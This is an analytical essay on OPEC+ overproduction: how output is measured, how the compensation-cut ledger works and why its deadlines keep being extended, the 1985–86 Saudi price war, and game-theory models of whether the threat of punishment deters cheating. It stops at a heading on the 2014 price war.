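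The UAE's target was 2.912 mb/d in 2024 and early 2025. OPEC's secondary sources put its output close to that, but the IEA's estimates were about 0.3 mb/d higher, which would be an excess of roughly 10%. OPEC had stopped using the IEA's figures in 2022, so the difference didn't affect the UAE's official conformity. The IEA's figure is plausible because the UAE had the largest average excess in Dibooglu and AlGudhea's study and had since spent heavily on new capacity. The UAE left the group on 1 May 2026 and no longer has a quota, which lowers the group's recorded overproduction even if no country produces less.

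### Kazakhstan's foreign-operated fields

Kazakhstan gets about 70% of its oil from three projects, Tengiz, Kashagan and Karachaganak. Foreign companies lead all three under long contracts. Chevron owns half of the venture that operates Tengiz, ExxonMobil owns a quarter, and the Kazakh state oil company owns 20%. Eni, Shell and TotalEnergies are among the main partners in the other two.

In January 2025 Chevron started up an expansion at Kazakhstan's Tengiz field designed to add about 260,000 b/d. Kazakhstan's target was 1.468 mb/d, and by March its output had reached about 1.85 mb/d. That April the energy minister, Erlan Akkenzhenov, said that the government could not reduce output at three projects because foreign companies controlled them, and that cutting output at older fields could ruin those fields.

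This argument has some force. If the three projects produced 70% of Kazakhstan's 1.86 mb/d in May 2026, its other fields produced about 0.56 mb/d. To remove the excess of 0.27 mb/d from those fields alone, Kazakhstan would have had to cut their output by almost half.

But the contracts don't rule out cuts at the large projects. The government got the companies to reduce output in the spring of 2020, when demand had collapsed. Cuts at a high oil price would cost the companies much more, and they might demand compensation. The government also knew about the Tengiz expansion well in advance, since Chevron and its partners had approved it in 2016, seven years before Kazakhstan promised the voluntary cuts of 2023. The government could have asked for a higher baseline or refused to make those cuts.

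The most effective limit on Kazakh output has been the Caspian Pipeline Consortium's pipeline, which carries more than 80% of the country's crude exports to the Black Sea. Haidar reported in August 2026 that attacks near its terminal had disrupted loading. Further restrictions could force producers to cut output regardless of the quota.

### Has better measurement reduced overproduction?

No study has compared members' behaviour before and after OPEC adopted outside estimates in 1996. Saudi Arabia's overproduction averaged 4.1% for 1986–2004 and 3.2% for 1995–2007, but these figures are little help in judging whether behaviour changed, because the periods overlap and the difference is small.

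Recent improvements in compliance can also come from higher quotas. Iraq's excess fell from 0.20 mb/d in early 2024 to 0.06 mb/d in October 2026 because ministers had raised its quota by 0.43 mb/d. Its output rose over the same period, from about 4.20 to 4.49 mb/d.

Kazakhstan is the clearest evidence that measurement alone doesn't stop overproduction. Most of its exports pass through one pipeline to one terminal, so outsiders can count them far more easily than they can count tankers leaving the Gulf. Yet in March 2025, after decades of better tracking, the secondary sources put Kazakhstan 26% over its quota. The CIA's estimates had put the UAE over by the same percentage in May 1985, when OPEC depended on accountants whom some members refused to help. Two cases can't establish a trend, and overproduction might have been worse without measurement, but there is little evidence in the record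 that better estimates have reduced it. They have mainly made it easier to agree on how much a member owes.

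## Making overproducers compensate with later cuts

In June 2020, OPEC+ began requiring members that overproduced to compensate with later cuts. That spring, after the pandemic sharply reduced demand for oil, the alliance had agreed to cut production by 9.7 mb/d, the largest cut in its history, but in May its members delivered only 87% of it. On 6 June, ministers told countries that fell short in May and June to make up the shortfall from July to September, in addition to the cuts they had already promised.

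Every month the OPEC Secretariat compares a member's quota with the average of the secondary sources' estimates and adjusts what the member owes:

debt at end of month = debt at start of month + output − quota

A member reduces its accumulated overproduction by producing below its quota. It proposes its own compensation schedule, usually with a figure for each month, and the Secretariat publishes it.

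OPEC states these debts in barrels per day, which is confusing because a debt is an amount of oil, not a rate. A country that exceeds its quota by 0.10 mb/d for three months appears to owe "0.30 mb/d", although it never exceeded its quota by that much. A clearer unit is the mb/d-month, which is 1 mb/d for a month, or about 30 million barrels.

### A worked ledger

Suppose a member has a baseline of 2.20 mb/d and a quota of 2.00. It pumps 2.10 for six months, so it owes 0.60 mb/d-months, and it promises to repay 0.10 a month over the next six. Instead it merely meets its quota:

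| Period | Output (mb/d) | Debt at the end (mb/d-months) | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 2.10 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Months 7–12, as promised | 1.90 | 0 | 150% |
| Months 7–12, as delivered | 2.00 | 0.60 | 100% |

The member still owes about 18 million barrels, worth $1.44 billion at $80 a barrel. Yet its conformity for the second half of the year is 100%, because that measure compares output with the ordinary quota. Its conformity with the 1.90 mb/d it had promised is 67%, because it made only 0.20 mb/d of a 0.30 mb/d cut. When the deadline arrives, ministers can extend it by six months, and the member can submit the same schedule again.

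Measurement errors also build up in the ledger if they always go in the same direction. If the secondary sources overestimate a country's production by 0.05 mb/d for two years, the country will appear to owe 36 million barrels that it never overproduced.

### Debtors on the monitoring committee

The Joint Ministerial Monitoring Committee (JMMC) reviews the Secretariat's figures. Ministers renewed its mandate in June 2026, according to Alriyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*. Every two months, the committee examines the oil market, production and whether members are keeping to their quotas. It can hold extra meetings or ask for a meeting of all the ministers, but it can't fine members or lower their quotas.

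Kommersant lists the committee's members as Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Algeria and Venezuela. Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia, the three countries with the most published overproduction to make up for in 2024, therefore help to review their own compensating cuts. Venezuela has no quota, so it can't have any overproduction to make up for.

### The first debts and their seven extensions

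By August 2020 the JMMC had calculated that members owed 2.31 mb/d-months for May to July, about 71 million barrels. To repay this by the end of September, the debtors would have had to produce almost 1.2 mb/d below their combined quotas for two months. They didn't, and ministers extended the deadline seven times:

| Decision | Deadline for repayment |
|---|---|
| 6 June 2020 | End of September 2020 |
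| 17 September 2020 | End of December 2020 |
| 3 December 2020 | End of March 2021 |
| 4 March 2021 | End of July 2021 |
| 1 April 2021 | End of September 2021 |
| 1 September 2021 | End of December 2021 |
| 2 December 2021 | End of June 2022 |
| 2 June 2022 | End of December 2022 |

The period for making compensating cuts had grown from three months to thirty. Some extensions covered new overproduction as well as the original excess, so a later deadline doesn't prove that no member had made any of its cuts.

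Iraq compensated for part of its overproduction. Its quota for May to July 2020 was 3.592 mb/d, and the secondary sources estimated its output at about 4.17, 3.72 and 3.75 mb/d in those months, a total excess of roughly 0.85 mb/d-months. In August, after pressure from Saudi Arabia, Iraq promised to produce 0.40 mb/d below its quota that month and to make about the same cut in September. Its quota had risen to 3.804 mb/d, and it produced about 3.65 mb/d in August and 3.7 in September. These cuts totaled about 0.25 mb/d-months, less than a third of the 0.80 it had promised.

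Even that repayment came partly from the higher quota. Iraq's August output was still above the limit it had broken in July. If it had kept pumping 3.75 mb/d, it would have been credited with about 0.05 mb/d of compensation without cutting production.

### Debts since January 2024

The current pledge covers overproduction only since January 2024, so older debts no longer count. In April 2024 the JMMC asked countries that had exceeded their quotas in the first quarter to submit repayment plans. OPEC then published these totals:

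| Published | Months covered | Iraq (mb/d-months) | Kazakhstan (mb/d-months) | Russia (mb/d-months) | Promised end of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | January–March | 0.602 | 0.389 | Not listed | December 2024 |
| July 2024 | January–June | 1.184 | 0.620 | 0.480 | September 2025 |
| August 2024 | January–July | 1.440 | 0.699 | Not updated | September 2025 |

For the first half of the year, Iraq owed cuts of about 36 million barrels, Kazakhstan 19 million and Russia 15 million.

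Iraq's first plan required it to produce an average of 0.075 mb/d below its quota from May to December. Instead, it exceeded the quota by an average of 0.19 mb/d from April to June, almost the same as in the first quarter, and by 0.26 mb/d in July. Within three months of the plan's publication, Iraq's accumulated excess had more than doubled. Kazakhstan reduced its average excess from 0.13 mb/d in the first quarter to 0.08 mb/d in the second, but its accumulated excess was still growing too.

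Countries also timed their compensation cuts around oilfield operations. Russia planned its extra cuts for October and November 2024 and then for March to September 2025, avoiding the coldest months, when shutting wells is difficult. Kazakhstan scheduled a large repayment for October 2024, when its Kashagan field was due to close for maintenance. The closure took the country's output below quota that month. Kazakhstan would probably have done the maintenance anyway, so it gave up little extra output to make this repayment, although the closure still reduced the supply of oil to the market.

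In December 2024 ministers moved the deadline for compensating to the end of June 2026. By the following spring the number of countries that had to compensate had grown to seven, including Saudi Arabia, which had only a small amount to make up. Under a schedule published in March 2025, they were to produce between 0.189 and 0.435 mb/d below their quotas each month, and an April revision raised the range to between 0.196 and 0.520 mb/d. S&P Global (2025) reported that these countries were submitting revised plans every month and that Iraq and Kazakhstan had the most persistent trouble meeting theirs.

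S&P Global estimated that the countries with quotas together produced 0.171 mb/d too much in April 2025. Even in the month with the smallest cuts, the new schedule required output 0.196 mb/d below quota. If the countries with no compensation to make met their quotas exactly, the others produced at least 0.37 mb/d more in April than they had promised that same month.

Iraq did better in early 2025, when the secondary sources estimated its output at close to its quota of 4.0 mb/d. As in the worked ledger, this mostly kept its debt from growing but did not repay it. Kazakhstan was still over its quota in May 2026, a month before the deadline. By Petroleum Economist's estimate, Kazakhstan's excess of 0.27 mb/d that month added 8.4 million barrels to its debt, nearly half of what it had accumulated in the first six months of 2024.

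### Repayment under rising quotas

OPEC+ was raising quotas for much of the time that members were supposed to be repaying. The figures for early 2026 come from Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes* (2025):

| Country | Output, first half of 2024 (mb/d) | Quota at that time (mb/d) | Quota, early 2026 (mb/d) | Quota, December 2026 (mb/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 4.20 | 4.000 | 4.273 | 4.431 |
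| Kazakhstan | 1.57 | 1.468 | 1.569 | 1.628 |
| Russia | About 9.3 | About 9.2 | 9.574 | 9.949 |

Under the December quotas, each of the three could make up for its overproduction in early 2024 by returning to its output from that period. At 4.20 mb/d, Iraq would be about 0.23 mb/d below its quota and would offset its 36 million excess barrels in about five months. Kazakhstan would need about eleven months.

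The group's announcements have presented this as an advantage. When the seven countries that coordinate the voluntary cuts raised their targets again in July 2026, World Oil's *OPEC+ to raise oil production by 188,000 bpd in August* (2026) reported that the increase would let participants speed up compensation. That is arithmetically true, because a member that holds its output steady while its quota rises repays more each month.

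Compensating by forgoing a quota increase is a real sacrifice if the member would otherwise have used the whole increase, because other members can raise their output and it can't. But oil importers and traders who hear of a "compensation cut" may expect less oil on the market, when the overproducer's output may only be growing more slowly. It also matters whether the overproducer holds its output steady. Kazakhstan's quota rose by about 0.04 mb/d between May and September 2026, far too little to cover an excess of 0.27 mb/d.

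New baselines could produce the same effect in 2027. The lower estimate of Iraq's capacity implies a quota of about 4.67 mb/d. Iraq's October 2026 output of 4.49 mb/d was slightly over its quota for that month, but under the new quota the same output would count as a repayment of 0.18 mb/d each month.

### War losses and the UAE's departure

The war with Iran and Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil facilities have cut some overproducers' output by far more than any compensation plan required. If OPEC+ counted all of Iraq's May 2026 shortfall of 2.93 mb/d as compensation, about 12 days of it would offset Iraq's overproduction from the first half of 2024. About 11 days of Russia's October shortfall of 1.28 mb/d would offset Russia's overproduction from the same period.

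Whether such losses should count depends on what compensation is for. If it is meant to offset the extra oil that a country earlier added to world supply, involuntary losses do this as well as deliberate cuts. If it is meant to penalize overproduction, crediting output lost to a bombed refinery or a closed shipping route does not do so, because the country would have lost that output whether or not it had overproduced. Kazakhstan's use of maintenance in 2024 is a precedent for counting oil that a country would not have produced anyway, but Kazakhstan had at least included the maintenance in a schedule it submitted in advance.

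The seven renewed the pledge in July 2026, while Iraq's output was still severely restricted, but didn't say whether wartime losses count as compensation. If they do, Iraq and Russia have probably offset their past overproduction several times over, and Kazakhstan has most of the remaining cuts to make. If they don't, Iraq has to hold back oil to compensate just as it recovers its lost exports.

A simpler weakness, shown by the UAE's departure, is that a country that leaves can no longer compensate because it has no quota to produce below. The UAE was one of the seven countries that owed cuts in 2025 and one of the eight that promised full compensation that November. By June, after it had left, only seven countries were making the pledge.

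The UAE's official debt was modest, but the IEA's higher estimates of its output would add about 110 million barrels a year, three times Iraq's published debt for the first half of 2024. If the IEA was right, the UAE may have left behind a far larger debt than the official figures showed.

### The deadline of December 2026

On 7 June 2026 the seven countries extended the compensation period again, to the end of December, according to ANI's *OPEC+ Nations Increase Oil Output by 188,000 bpd in July* (2026). All the ministers, meeting the same day, repeated that conformity and compensation were critically important.

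The seven countries met again on 6 September and paused their quota increases. Xinhua's *OPEC+ to pause oil output increase in October* (2026) gives no new deadline for the compensating cuts, and the December deadline seems not to have changed.

Compensation is also missing from the Russian government's summary of the ministerial meeting on 29 November. According to the summary, ministers confirmed that the JMMC would examine the market and production levels, whereas the June decisions had also named conformity and included a separate line on compensation. The summary may omit details, so this doesn't show that ministers abandoned the mechanism, but it contains no sign that they extended it beyond December.

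Ministers have given the JMMC responsibility for compensation. The seven had been meeting every month to review the market, conformity and compensation. Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, said after the November meeting that these sessions would end because the voluntary cuts had been fully reversed, according to Interfax's *ОПЕК+ остался без квот на добычу в 2027 году из-за разногласий* (2026). He expected the JMMC to meet next in late January or early February. Unless ministers act sooner, the compensation period will expire at least three weeks before the next expected review.

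### Why overproducers agree to repay

A member that agrees to compensate with later cuts gives up very little. It keeps the revenue from the extra oil, stays in the group and sets its own schedule for the cuts. Refusing would start a quarrel with Saudi Arabia and might prompt the others to abandon their own cuts, which would lower the price of all the oil the member sells. The promise also helps the other members, because ministers can announce a united position and, when quotas are rising, argue that the overproducers' extra cuts will offset part of the new supply.

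Even a member that intends to make its compensating cuts has reason to delay them, because the barrels it owes carry no interest. In the worked ledger, the overproducer sells 18 million barrels for $1.44 billion. Suppose its government borrows at 8%, and it withholds the same number of barrels a year later, when the price is also $80. Having the money a year earlier is worth about $107 million.

A change in the oil price can matter much more. If the member overproduces at $100 a barrel and makes the compensating cuts at $70, it gains another $540 million, and if the prices are reversed, it loses the same amount. Since the member chooses the schedule and can revise it monthly, it can try to delay the cuts until the price is low. But a low price reduces the government's revenue, so the cheapest month to withhold oil may also be the month when the government can least afford to.

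A country faces no direct penalty for missing a compensation cut. The missed amount moves to later months, which makes the remaining schedule steeper and less believable. A country that has to make up 0.60 mb/d-months over six months must hold back 0.10 mb/d each month. If it holds back nothing for the first four months, it must hold back 0.30 mb/d in each of the last two, and ministers then have to choose between an implausible plan and an extension. Their record since 2020 gives the country good reason to expect an extension.

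### The case for keeping a ledger

The mechanism's defenders can point out that OPEC+ has no better way to deal with a member that won't comply. Expelling a member such as Kazakhstan would free it from its quota without reducing the supply of oil. Cancelling the cuts it owes would show other members that they could overproduce without making up for it later. Publishing those cuts keeps the country in the agreement, puts on record that it broke its promise and gives the other members an exact figure to demand.

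Iraq's behaviour in 2020 is the best evidence that making overproducers compensate can work. Its output fell by about 0.5 mb/d between May and August, from well above its quota to slightly below it. Saudi Arabia could ask for a specific number of barrels by a specific month, and Iraq publicly committed to nearly all of them. The compensation requirement can't explain the whole fall, because May was the first month of the new cuts and Iraq needed time to arrange them with the foreign companies in its fields. In September, the Saudi energy minister publicly criticised members that tried to hide overproduction, and the UAE, which had exceeded its quota in August, promised to compensate.

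Both cases date from the mechanism's first summer, when oil was cheap and members had just been through a price war. Kazakhstan has faced similar pressure since 2024, with larger cuts owed and a published schedule for making them, but has continued to overproduce. By 2025 other members were raising output partly to punish Kazakhstan and Iraq, which they would have had little need to do if the compensation mechanism had been working.

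EU fisheries regulators use a stricter version of this system. When a country exceeds its catch quota, the European Commission deducts the excess from a later quota, and for large excesses it deducts up to twice the amount. The country doesn't set the schedule for these deductions. OPEC+ would need the overproducing member's consent to do the same, but it may have a chance to get it in June 2027, when ministers are due to set output levels using the new capacity assessments. Iraq wants a larger quota, and the other members could insist on first subtracting the overproduction it hasn't yet compensated for.

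Deducting Iraq's overproduction from early 2024 (1.184 mb/d-months) over a year would lower its quota by only about 0.10 mb/d. If the quota rose to 4.67 mb/d, Iraq would still be allowed 4.57 mb/d after the deduction, more than it was producing in October 2026.

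## The Saudi price war of 1985–86 and the theory of punishment

OPEC can't take oil back from a member without its consent, but the other members can lower the price of all the oil it sells by pumping more themselves. Saudi Arabia did this in late 1985, after several years of pumping less to keep prices up.

### Saudi Arabia as swing producer

A swing producer changes its own output to keep total supply in line with demand at a chosen price. If demand fell by 0.5 mb/d, or if another member overproduced by that much, Saudi Arabia cut 0.5 mb/d and OPEC's official price held. Gately (1986), in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*, analysed how this ended. The economist James Griffin published quarterly output figures in a comment on the paper:

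| Average output (mb/d) | 1981 | July–September 1985 | April–June 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 9.8 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Iran and Iraq | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Other members | 10.6 | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| OPEC | 22.8 | 15.1 | 18.6 |

OPEC's output fell by 7.7 mb/d between 1981 and the summer of 1985, and Saudi Arabia accounted for 7.3 mb/d of that. Most other members also cut output, but Iran and Iraq, recovering from the worst of their war losses, increased theirs by nearly as much as those members had cut. In August 1985 Saudi output was down to 2.2 mb/d, according to Griffin (1992), in *OPEC and World Oil Prices*. That was 15% of OPEC's total, although the Saudi quota entitled the country to 27%.

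Saudi Arabia lost gas as well as income when it cut oil production, because much of its gas came out of the ground with the oil. Fadhil Chalabi, who had been OPEC's deputy secretary general, mentioned the gas problem, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Saudi Arabia again key to global crude oil market outlook*.

The swing role also made overproduction more attractive. In the invented example from earlier, a member that pumped an extra 0.2 mb/d gained only $14.2 million a day because the extra oil lowered the price slightly. If Saudi Arabia cuts 0.2 mb/d in response, the price stays at $80, so the overproducer gains the full $16 million a day and Saudi Arabia loses the same amount.

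### Netback pricing

Saudi Arabia said it wanted to raise its output back to its quota of 4.35 mb/d. According to Hartshorn's *Netbacks and the Price Collapse*, that meant adding about 2 mb/d to its exports, roughly trebling them. To win buyers for the extra oil, it changed how it priced its crude.

A refiner that buys crude at a fixed price takes a risk, because weeks pass before it has shipped and processed the oil and sold the petrol and diesel. Under netback pricing, the seller works backwards from what those products fetch:

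crude price = value of products − shipping and refining costs − refiner's agreed margin

Suppose shipping and refining cost $2 a barrel and the agreed margin is $0.50:

| Value of products from one barrel | Refiner's profit if crude costs a fixed $28 | Netback price of crude | Refiner's profit under netback |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30.50 | $0.50 | $28 | $0.50 |
| $25.50 | −$4.50 | $23 | $0.50 |
| $15.50 | −$14.50 | $13 | $0.50 |

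With its margin guaranteed, a refiner had reason to process as much Saudi crude as it could, even if the extra petrol and diesel pushed prices down, because Saudi Arabia bore the loss. Many other OPEC countries adopted netback pricing in the last quarter of 1985, and stocks in industrial countries rose by about 7% between August and February, when they normally fall.

*What else did the price crash do*, a 1986 article in the newsletter Energy Detente, argued that netback pricing was a consequence of the crash and not its cause. This is partly right. If nobody had pumped more oil, netback contracts would just have tracked the product market. But they let Saudi Arabia sell a lot of extra oil quickly without guessing how low a price would attract buyers.

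### What the price collapse cost

The price of crude fell from about $28 a barrel in November 1985 to $12 in March 1986. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* puts the whole fall at 70%, from $32 to below $10. OPEC's output rose by about 4 mb/d between August 1985 and mid-1986, and Saudi Arabia accounted for more than half of the increase.

The revenues in the table are Griffin's output figures multiplied by $28 a barrel for the summer of 1985 and $12 for the spring of 1986. They are only approximate because they don't account for discounts or oil used domestically.

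| | Output, July–September 1985 (mb/d) | Output, April–June 1986 (mb/d) | Revenue before ($ million a day) | Revenue after ($ million a day) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2.5 | 4.7 | 70 | 56 | −19% |
| Kuwait | 0.8 | 1.4 | 22 | 17 | −25% |
| UAE | 1.2 | 1.5 | 34 | 18 | −46% |
| Algeria | 0.6 | 0.6 | 17 | 7 | −57% |
| Iran | 2.4 | 2.1 | 67 | 25 | −63% |
| All members except Saudi Arabia | 12.6 | 13.9 | 353 | 167 | −53% |

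A country's loss depended mainly on whether it could pump more oil, and hardly at all on whether it had exceeded its quota. The UAE, which the CIA estimated was producing far over its quota in May 1985, raised output along with Saudi Arabia and lost a smaller share of its revenue than Algeria. Mexico, which was not an OPEC member, had to cut its output.

By the summer the price was too low for Saudi Arabia as well. Gately calculated that at $12 the kingdom would have earned more by cutting output on its own and letting the price recover to between $16 and $20. In August, ministers meeting in Geneva agreed that almost every member would cut output. The Saudi royal family dismissed Yamani, the oil minister, later that year because it wanted higher prices instead of higher volumes, according to Offshore Engineer's *OPEC and How it Has Dealt with Oil Price Crashes*. Around the turn of the year,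 the four American partners in Aramco, the Saudi oil company, agreed to buy its crude at a fixed $18, which ended netback pricing. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Losing Grip on Oil Prices* reported that Saudi Arabia was then resuming its role as swing producer.

### Punishment or a shrinking market

The National's *Thanks to stronger oil demand 2013 will not mirror 1986* describes the price war as punishment, with Yamani raising output to hurt OPEC rivals such as Nigeria, Algeria and Iraq that had taken advantage of Saudi restraint. Griffin's figures show that Iraqi output rose from 1.0 mb/d in 1981 to 1.5 mb/d in the summer of 1985, while Nigerian and Algerian output fell. Nigeria and Algeria could still have exceeded their quotas, which had also fallen.

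Robert Mabro of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies instead blamed a "double squeeze" of falling world demand and growing supply from outside OPEC (Mabro 1986, in *The impact of oil prices on demand, supplies and the petroleum industry*). The high prices of the 1970s had caused both by encouraging consumers to use less oil and companies to drill in places such as the North Sea.

The sizes of these effects support Mabro's view. Demand for OPEC's oil fell by about 12 mb/d between 1980 and 1985. World demand fell by only 5 to 7 mb/d, so competitors outside OPEC must have taken most of the rest. Overproduction by other members was much smaller, at about 0.8 mb/d. If Saudi Arabia's quota of 4.35 mb/d was 27% of the total, the other members' quotas came to about 11.8 mb/d, and they produced 12.6 mb/d in the summer of 1985. If they had all complied, Saudi Arabia could have pumped about 3.3 mb/d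 instead of 2.5. That would still have been 1 mb/d below its quota and a third of its 1981 output.

There is also evidence that the price was too high for Saudi Arabia's own good. Griffin used the Lerner index, a measure of market power:

Lerner index = (price − cost) ÷ price

A seller maximises its long-run profit by setting a price at which this index equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand for its product. The elasticity is the percentage by which its sales fall when the price rises by 1%. By 1985 Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the UAE, Qatar and Libya sold so little of the world's oil that small changes in demand or in rival supply were large relative to their sales. Griffin estimated the elasticity of demand for their oil at 4.5, which implies a profit-maximising index of 0.22, but the actual index was 0.78. The elasticities are rough, but they would have to be too high by a factor of more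 than three for the 1985 price to have maximised long-run profit.

Gately reached a similar conclusion by simulating different prices. For Saudi Arabia and its neighbours, a price of $18 produced about as much revenue in 1986 as $26 did, and more for the next several years. At $26, they would have had to keep restricting output well into the 1990s. They would therefore have had a good reason to let the price fall even if every other member had been honest.

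Two details of the campaign also fit badly with the idea that it was purely punishment. In January 1986 Yamani demanded that Britain and other producers outside OPEC restrain their output, though they had no quotas to break, and warned that prices might otherwise fall below $15 (*Sharp drop in oil prices*). And in the first quarter of 1986 Saudi Arabia had only stopped holding back output to make room for other producers, and its production of 4.3 mb/d was still within its own quota.

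### When the threat of punishment deters

Even if Saudi Arabia had other motives, the price war showed members what overproduction could lead to. To study whether the threat of a price war deters overproduction, game theorists treat the agreement as a game that the same players repeat many times.

Suppose that in each period a member earns C if everyone complies, D if it cheats without the others noticing, and P once they are punishing it. D is larger than C, and C is larger than P. The member gives next period's income a weight of δ, so δ = 0.9 means that a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. If the others detect cheating after k periods and then punish forever, its two options are worth:

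complying = C ÷ (1 − δ)

cheating = [D(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P] ÷ (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good when:

δ^k ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − P)

With C = 10, D = 15 and P = 4, the right-hand side is 5 ÷ 11, or about 0.45. Slower detection means that only more patient members comply:

| Periods before detection (k) | Lowest δ at which the member complies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

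How demanding these thresholds are depends on the length of a period. The economist Morris Adelman argued that many OPEC governments discounted the future at 20% a year or more, because they were politically insecure and had already committed most of their income. Even at 20% a year, the monthly δ is about 0.985. At that rate, a member with the payoffs above would comply even if detection took four years. Late production statistics are therefore not enough to explain overproduction in the early 1980s.

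The assumption of permanent punishment matters more. A patient member with these payoffs gains 5 in each period of undetected cheating and loses 6 in each period of punishment, so to deter cheating, the punishment has to last at least five-sixths as long as the cheating did. In Griffin's data, the other members were persistently above their quotas from 1983 until August 1985. Two and a half years of cheating would require at least 25 months of punishment, but the price war lasted about a year.

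The condition also explains why Saudi Arabia stopped cooperating. Griffin and Neilson (1994), in *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards*, found that the country gave up the swing role when its profits fell below the Cournot level. Producers earn this level of profit without an agreement, when each chooses its most profitable output given the others' output. In the notation above, C had fallen below P. If C is 3 and P is 4, the right-hand side becomes 12 ÷ 11. Since δ can't exceed 1, complying isn't worthwhile however patient the country is.

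### Price wars when nobody has cheated

With perfect information, members would have to carry out the threat only if somebody broke the agreement. A sufficient threat would deter everyone, so there would never be a price war. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that price wars can occur when members can't observe one another's output.

In their model, each member knows its own output and sees the market price. Members can't observe demand directly, so a low price may mean that someone overproduced or that demand was weak. They agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all go back to Cournot output for a fixed time and then return to restraint.

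If the members choose the trigger and the length of the price war well, none of them cheats. Price wars still start, because demand sometimes falls. The members know that weak demand caused the low prices, but they have to go through with the price war anyway. If they excused low prices, each of them would gain by overproducing and blaming demand. Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry, with numbers close to estimates for American railway cartels in the 1880s, in which a ten-week price war breaks out about once a year even though nobody cheats.

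The price is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose oil averages $80, changes in demand move it with a standard deviation of $8, and the trigger is $70. If everyone complies, the price falls below the trigger in 10.6% of months. If one member overproduces by 0.2 mb/d and lowers the average to $79.20, it does so in 12.5% of months. Most price wars would therefore result from weak demand rather than cheating, and a member that cheated would barely increase the risk of one. Members can reduce the number of price wars by accepting a somewhat lower price in normal times, because this also makes cheating less profitable.

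Direct estimates of output reveal cheating much better than prices do. With the standard error calculated earlier for one outside estimate, a limit set so that a compliant country is falsely accused in 5% of months would catch an excess of 0.2 mb/d in about 35% of months. Cheating on that scale would make an accusation seven times as likely, but a price below the trigger only 1.2 times as likely. An output estimate also identifies the country responsible, so the others can put pressure on it before resorting to a price war. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied the reverse of Green and Porter's case, with members able to see quantities but not the prices their rivals charge. This fits OPEC in the early 1980s in one respect, because secret discounts were widespread.

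Green and Porter's model doesn't describe 1985–86 well. Ministers had a fair idea of who was overproducing, even though members had obstructed OPEC's audit, and Saudi Arabia started the price war deliberately. In the model, all members punish together, but in 1985–86 Saudi Arabia and a few neighbours did most of the punishing.

The model may fit OPEC's longer history somewhat better. *Testing for the cartel in OPEC* (Almoguera, Douglas and Herrera, 2011) extended it to include competitors outside OPEC and applied it to 1974–2004. The paper found that OPEC switched between collusion and non-cooperation, and that collusion measurably raised prices in some periods. On average, though, members behaved much like Cournot producers with no agreement.

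### Was punishing the best Saudi strategy?

In *The Incentive to Cheat*, Griffin and Xiong (1997) estimated what members would earn from different strategies. They concluded that punishment was a dominant strategy for Saudi Arabia, meaning the best choice whatever the other members did.

They also found that depletion considerably reduces the incentive to cheat. Suppose a barrel sells for $28 now and will sell for $40 in ten years. A government that discounts at 5% a year values the later sale at about $25, so it gains only $3 by selling now. At 20%, it values the later sale at about $6 and gains $22 by selling now. Impatient governments therefore have much more reason to overproduce.

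OPEC's quotas favoured small producers. At 1989 rates of output, Indonesia and Algeria would have used up their known reserves in 22 or 23 years, while Saudi reserves would have lasted 138 years. The favourable quotas gave small producers more to lose if the agreement collapsed, which Griffin and Xiong found weakened their incentive to cheat but did not eliminate it.

Griffin had made a similar case for punishment in 1986, calling the Saudi policy "a no-lose gambit" in a comment on Gately's paper. If the price collapse restored discipline, Saudi Arabia could return to the old price and sell more oil. If it didn't, cheap oil would increase demand, and the countries with the largest reserves would benefit most.

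The results were less favourable. By 1989 Saudi Arabia was producing about 5.1 mb/d, nearly 60% more than its 1985 average. But the average price of oil imported into the United States had fallen from $30.56 to $17.59 a barrel in 1990 dollars. At those prices, Saudi Arabia's output was worth about 9% less than in 1985, and the rest of OPEC's about 18% less. As Levi observed, the effects of the crash lasted well over a decade.

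Saudi Arabia may still have been better off than if it had remained the swing producer, since its exports were heading towards zero. This is probably the best argument for Griffin and Xiong's conclusion, but it compares punishment with an exceptionally bad alternative. It is harder to show that driving the price to $12 was better than producing 4.35 mb/d and refusing to cut for anyone else.

Punishment did not end overproduction either. Griffin found that OPEC's total output mostly stayed within its quota until August 1985, because Saudi Arabia was offsetting the others' excess. After that, total output was regularly above quota. Saudi Arabia had switched to tit-for-tat, matching the others' overproduction to protect its market share. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Step Up Oil Output, Spark Market Free-for-All* reported that in October 1988 Saudi Arabia was again increasing output sharply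 to bring other members into line.

On paper, the first price war cost enough to deter overproduction. At $28 a barrel, an excess of 0.8 mb/d would have earned the other members about $20 billion over two and a half years. The price collapse cost them that much in less than four months. But no single small member could have prevented the collapse by complying, so each still had reason to take the extra revenue while it lasted.

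The punisher's own losses also weakened the threat. Griffin imagined a member that declares its quota unfair and announces that it will pump 0.5 mb/d more from now on. If the others believe it won't back down, a price war only costs them money, and they do better to accept the extra output. A government that expects this has good reason to appear stubborn, and in a weak market it can easily find a grievance to justify its demand.

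## The price wars of 2014 and 2020, and members that leave

According to *OPEC vs US shale* (Behar and Ritz, 2017), Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ali al-Naimi, said in 1998 that the kingdom had formally given up the swing role in the 1980s. In November 2014 he had to decide whether to resume it. Oil had cost more than $100 a barrel until the middle of that year, but demand was growing slowly and American shale output had nearly doubled in two years, from about 2.25 to 4.25 mb/d. By late November the price was below $80.

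On 27 November 2014, OPEC's ministers left their collective ceiling at 30 mb/d, and the price of oil kept falling. It averaged about $50 a barrel in 2015 and dipped below $30 in January 2016. Saudi output rose from about 9.6 mb/d to 10.5 by October 2016. The price war ended on 30 November 2016, when OPEC agreed to cut output by 1.2 mb/d. Russia and other outside producers joined ten days later.

### Shale producers or free riders

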